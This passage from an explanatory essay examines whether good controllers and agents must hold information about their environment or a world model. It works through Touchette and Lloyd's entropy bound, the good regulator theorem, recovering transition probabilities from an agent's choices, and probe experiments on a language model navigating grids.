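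An observer can sometimes apply this reasoning to a real device. A computer with a gigabyte of memory can store a complete table for only about 32 steps, even if each row takes just one bit. If the computer keeps responding well to unpredictable observations for thousands of steps, it can't be using a complete table and must be exploiting some regularity in the task. To draw this conclusion, the observer has to know the size of the memory as well as the trajectory.

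Altair also suggests requiring robustness. Any finite table has rows for only some sequences of observations, so a larger class of environments might contain situations that the table doesn't cover. An agent could still work out what to do in situations it hasn't met before.

Either remedy might still admit policies that are not agents. A rule such as "repeat whatever worked last time" is short and can succeed in many environments without predicting anything. It would fail where a single mistake is fatal, so whether it is excluded depends on how many such environments the class contains. Altair hopes for a formula that gives the least agent structure a machine-learning model could have, based on its size, running time and performance. There is no agreed measure of agent structure yet, so this conjecture can't yet be proved or refuted. Altair would be equally interested in a counterexample,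 a policy that performs robustly but is nothing like an agent.

Mathematicians have proved results only about smaller questions, mostly whether a successful system must have information about its environment or a model of it.

### How much information a controller must have

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 1999) compares controllers that respond to a system's state with controllers that act without observing it. It measures success by how much the system's entropy falls. Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify the system's state. If a system starts in one of eight equally likely states and always ends in the same one, its entropy falls from 3 bits to zero.

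Let X be the state before the controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The mutual information I(X;A) is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the original state. It is zero for a controller that acts blindly. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve, from any starting probabilities. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is then

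H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

So every bit of entropy reduction beyond B requires at least one bit of information about the state.

A lamp that starts on or off with equal probability gives a one-bit example. The controller can either press its switch or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the lamp's state more predictable, because pressing the switch swaps on and off and leaves the odds equal, so B is zero. A controller that sees the lamp can always leave it off by pressing the switch only when the lamp is on. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so the controller must have at least 1 bit of information about the lamp, and it has exactly 1 bit. If it misreads the lamp one time in ten, the lamp ends up off 90% of the time. The entropy then falls by only 0.53 bits, which is also how much information the controller has about the lamp.

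If the switch is replaced by a button that can only turn the lamp off, a blind controller can press the button every time, which makes B equal to 1 bit. The lamp still always ends up off, but the bound no longer implies that the controller has any information. The same is true of a lamp that goes out by itself, and of the probes in the crater.

The proof is short. Consider only the runs in which the controller performed one particular action, a. A blind controller could have performed a every time, so in these runs the entropy can fall by at most B:

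H(X | A = a) − H(Y | A = a) ≤ B.

Averaging over all the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B. On average, knowing the action can't make the final state more uncertain, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Therefore

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B.

B has to cover every set of starting probabilities because selecting runs by their action changes those probabilities. For example, the lamp was more likely to be on in the runs where a sighted controller pressed the switch.

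To use the bound, an observer needs the probabilities of the initial and final states over many runs. They don't need to see the actions or the states in between, or even to know which initial state led to which final state. Two piles of photographs of the lamp, one taken before the controller acted and one taken afterwards, would be enough. So some conclusions about the machinery don't require a full trajectory.

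But the observer also has to know B, which depends on how the system responds to each action. Someone who mistook the off button for an ordinary switch would set B to zero and conclude that a blind controller had one bit of information. This is the same mistake as choosing a default distribution without knowing about the craters.

The bound can also be much too low. Suppose a machine holds a string of five bits. If the controller enters the same string, the machine resets to 00000. Otherwise it keeps its string. A blind controller can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83 when all strings are equally likely. The bound then implies only 1.17 bits of information, although the controller uses four. An experimenter could improve the estimate by starting the machine only with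 strings that end in 1. The controller would then always succeed, the entropy would fall from 4 bits to 0, and the bound would rise to 3 bits.

Entropy also doesn't reflect whether an outcome is the desired one. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone's goal is to go out in clothes that suit the weather. A person who stays at home every day reaches a predictable outcome without looking outside, so B is 1 bit and the bound is useless here. But if each outfit suits only one kind of day, anyone who goes out suitably dressed every day must have a bit of information about the weather. To draw that conclusion, an observer has to specify the goal, which the original bound doesn't require.

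Even when the bound applies, it doesn't show how the controller got its information or what form the information takes. A street lamp on a timer has information about daylight without a light sensor. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) describes three agents that observe two random bits, only one of which determines the right action. The first agent stores only the useful bit, the second memorises the right action for all four combinations, and the third stores only the useless bit. The first two each have one bit of information about the right action, and the third has none. The measure can therefore detect useful information, but it can't distinguish the first agent from the second.

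### Is a good regulator a model?

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a stronger claim in the title of a 1970 paper, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their set-up, the outcome depends on the system's state and the regulator's response, and a good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes. The theorem covers only the simplest such regulators, and *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that it also assumes perfect knowledge of the state and deterministic mappings.

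A regulator of this kind always responds to the same state in the same way. If two responses to the same state led to different outcomes, dropping one would make the outcomes more predictable. If they led to the same outcome, the second response would be an unnecessary complication. Conant and Ashby regard this map from states to responses as the model.

Calling the map a model is fairly reasonable for the controller that presses the lamp's switch only when the lamp is on, because its two responses match the lamp's two states. But the controller with the off button presses it whatever the lamp is doing, so its map represents nothing about the lamp. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and doesn't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) likewise describes the theorem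 as proven only in limited settings. The map is physically present in that the regulator responds this way, but it doesn't have to predict anything.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including one whose sensors show only part of its environment. They assume that time passes in steps and that the agent and its environment are deterministic. The observer chooses which states of the combined system count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting state, the system stays in good states forever.

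A thermostat illustrates how the theorem works. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 21 degrees, turns it on when the room falls to 19, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, its temperature repeats the cycle 20, 21, 20, 19 forever. The thermostat sets the heater to "on" for the next step only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and to "off" only when it is at 20 or 21.

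An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs update correctly. With the heater on, a room at 19 or 20 degrees will next be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 is consistent with the reading but less precise. The theorem allows this loss of precision as a kind of forgetting.

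Virgo and colleagues prove that this always works. For each internal state of a good regulator, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it, and these lists behave like beliefs that the regulator updates consistently. Nothing in the thermostat stores the numbers 19 and 20, though. The model is the observer's interpretation, and the observer also has to choose the system's boundary and goal. The system's behaviour still limits the possible interpretations. If the heater cooled the room instead, the temperature would soon leave the range from 19 to 21, and the thermostat could not be regulating it successfully under any interpretation.

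The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial and that it may be unwise to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. Under their theorem, successful regulation and the existence of a model of this kind imply each other, so finding the model gives an observer no evidence beyond the regulation they already knew about. Measuring how much the attributed beliefs depend on what the agent senses would be more informative, but Virgo and colleagues leave that to later work.

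### Extracting a model by offering choices

Richens and colleagues set out to recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which depend less on interpretation. Their theorem applies to agents that accept instructions. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent can observe the state fully. The agent must also be deterministic and reasonably competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate.

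Suppose a robot replaces the mouse on the icy floor, where a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.75. An experimenter who doesn't know this number offers the robot a choice between two goals. One requires it to step left and then succeed in at most k of 100 attempts to move right. The other requires it to step right and then succeed in more than k of 100 attempts. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should choose the more probable goal. If k is 60, it should step right first, and if k is 90, it should step left. As k increases, a perfectly competent robot switches from right to left at 75, so the experimenter can infer a probability of about 0.75.

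If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the robot, goals with 101 stages and a failure rate of zero give an error of at most 0.06. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would give a small error if the goals are long enough. With 10,001 stages, that agent's error bound would be 0.02.

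Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered transition probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers also proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step doesn't need to have learned these probabilities, and that no method can recover them from its policy.

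This model is physically present in a stronger sense than the beliefs attributed to a thermostat, because anyone who can query the agent enough can calculate the environment's actual probabilities from its choices. But the model needn't be a separate part of the agent. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so a lookup table that made the same choices would also contain the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a policy can be seen as containing one implicitly.

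The method needs only a small part of each trajectory, since the robot's first step already shows which goal it has chosen. But it also needs many different goals, and evidence that the agent is competent at them. It therefore can't be applied to a system with a single fixed goal, like a tree or the rocket from Dynasys.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and agents that choose at random. For random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its first step would select the more probable goal half the time, so it would have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the ice. Below that rate, a robot that chooses at random must still learn the probabilities, but the guarantee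 is weaker. With goals of 201 stages and a failure rate of 0.1, the greatest possible error for the icy floor rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07. Cifuentes also showed that even agents competent at a much smaller range of goals contain a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concludes that if an agent bets on the results of actions and does well on average, its memory must distinguish most pairs of histories that call for clearly different bets. If its memory were the same after both histories in a pair, the agent couldn't tell them apart and would do badly after at least one. It couldn't do this for many pairs and still keep its average losses low. The result covers which situations the memory must distinguish, but not how the agent uses the distinction.

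### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can also examine a system's internals and compare them with its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open space to dense mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

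The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in grids without internal walls to 67% in the densest mazes. It also fell roughly in proportion to distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a preferred direction.

When the researchers placed a useless key in a grid that had no door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer who saw only the trajectory might reasonably have concluded that the key was one of the model's goals.

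To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what occupied each square. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal only roughly, but its best guesses were on average less than two steps away, even in the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls. In grids 11 squares wide, a simpler probe that could only add up the activations with fixed weights identified 39% of squares correctly, compared with 76% for the first probe.

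The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map the probe recovered. The last column below gives the share of the model's non-optimal moves that would have been optimal if this map had been correct.

| Grid width | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the recovered map | Mistakes explained by the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
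| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the recovered maps accounted for 58% of the mistakes. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some mistakes would fit an incorrect map by chance. On open ground, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a map with the goal in the wrong place could easily make a bad move look right. Comparing the recovered maps with maps that have the same number of randomly placed errors would show how much of the 58% is coincidence.

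The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than they fitted the recovered map at every size. If the model had been acting on exactly the map the probe found, its moves should have fitted that map better. The researchers note that they chose a single most likely position for the model and the goal, which discarded the uncertainty in the map. When they allowed several candidate positions, the recovered maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did. Part of that improvement is probably automatic, since more candidates make more moves count as optimal.

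The accuracy of the map recovered by the probes fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 42% to 66%. This suggests that information about the immediate move became easier to read as information about the surroundings became harder to read. Before reasoning, a probe also predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction.

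None of this shows that the model used the map to choose its moves. A car's fuel gauge accurately shows how full the tank is, but pushing the needle to "full" doesn't make the car go further. To test for a causal role, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different place. At the points in the text where the probes had found the map, changing one layer at a time had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the model gave its move. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and the causal link as an open problem.
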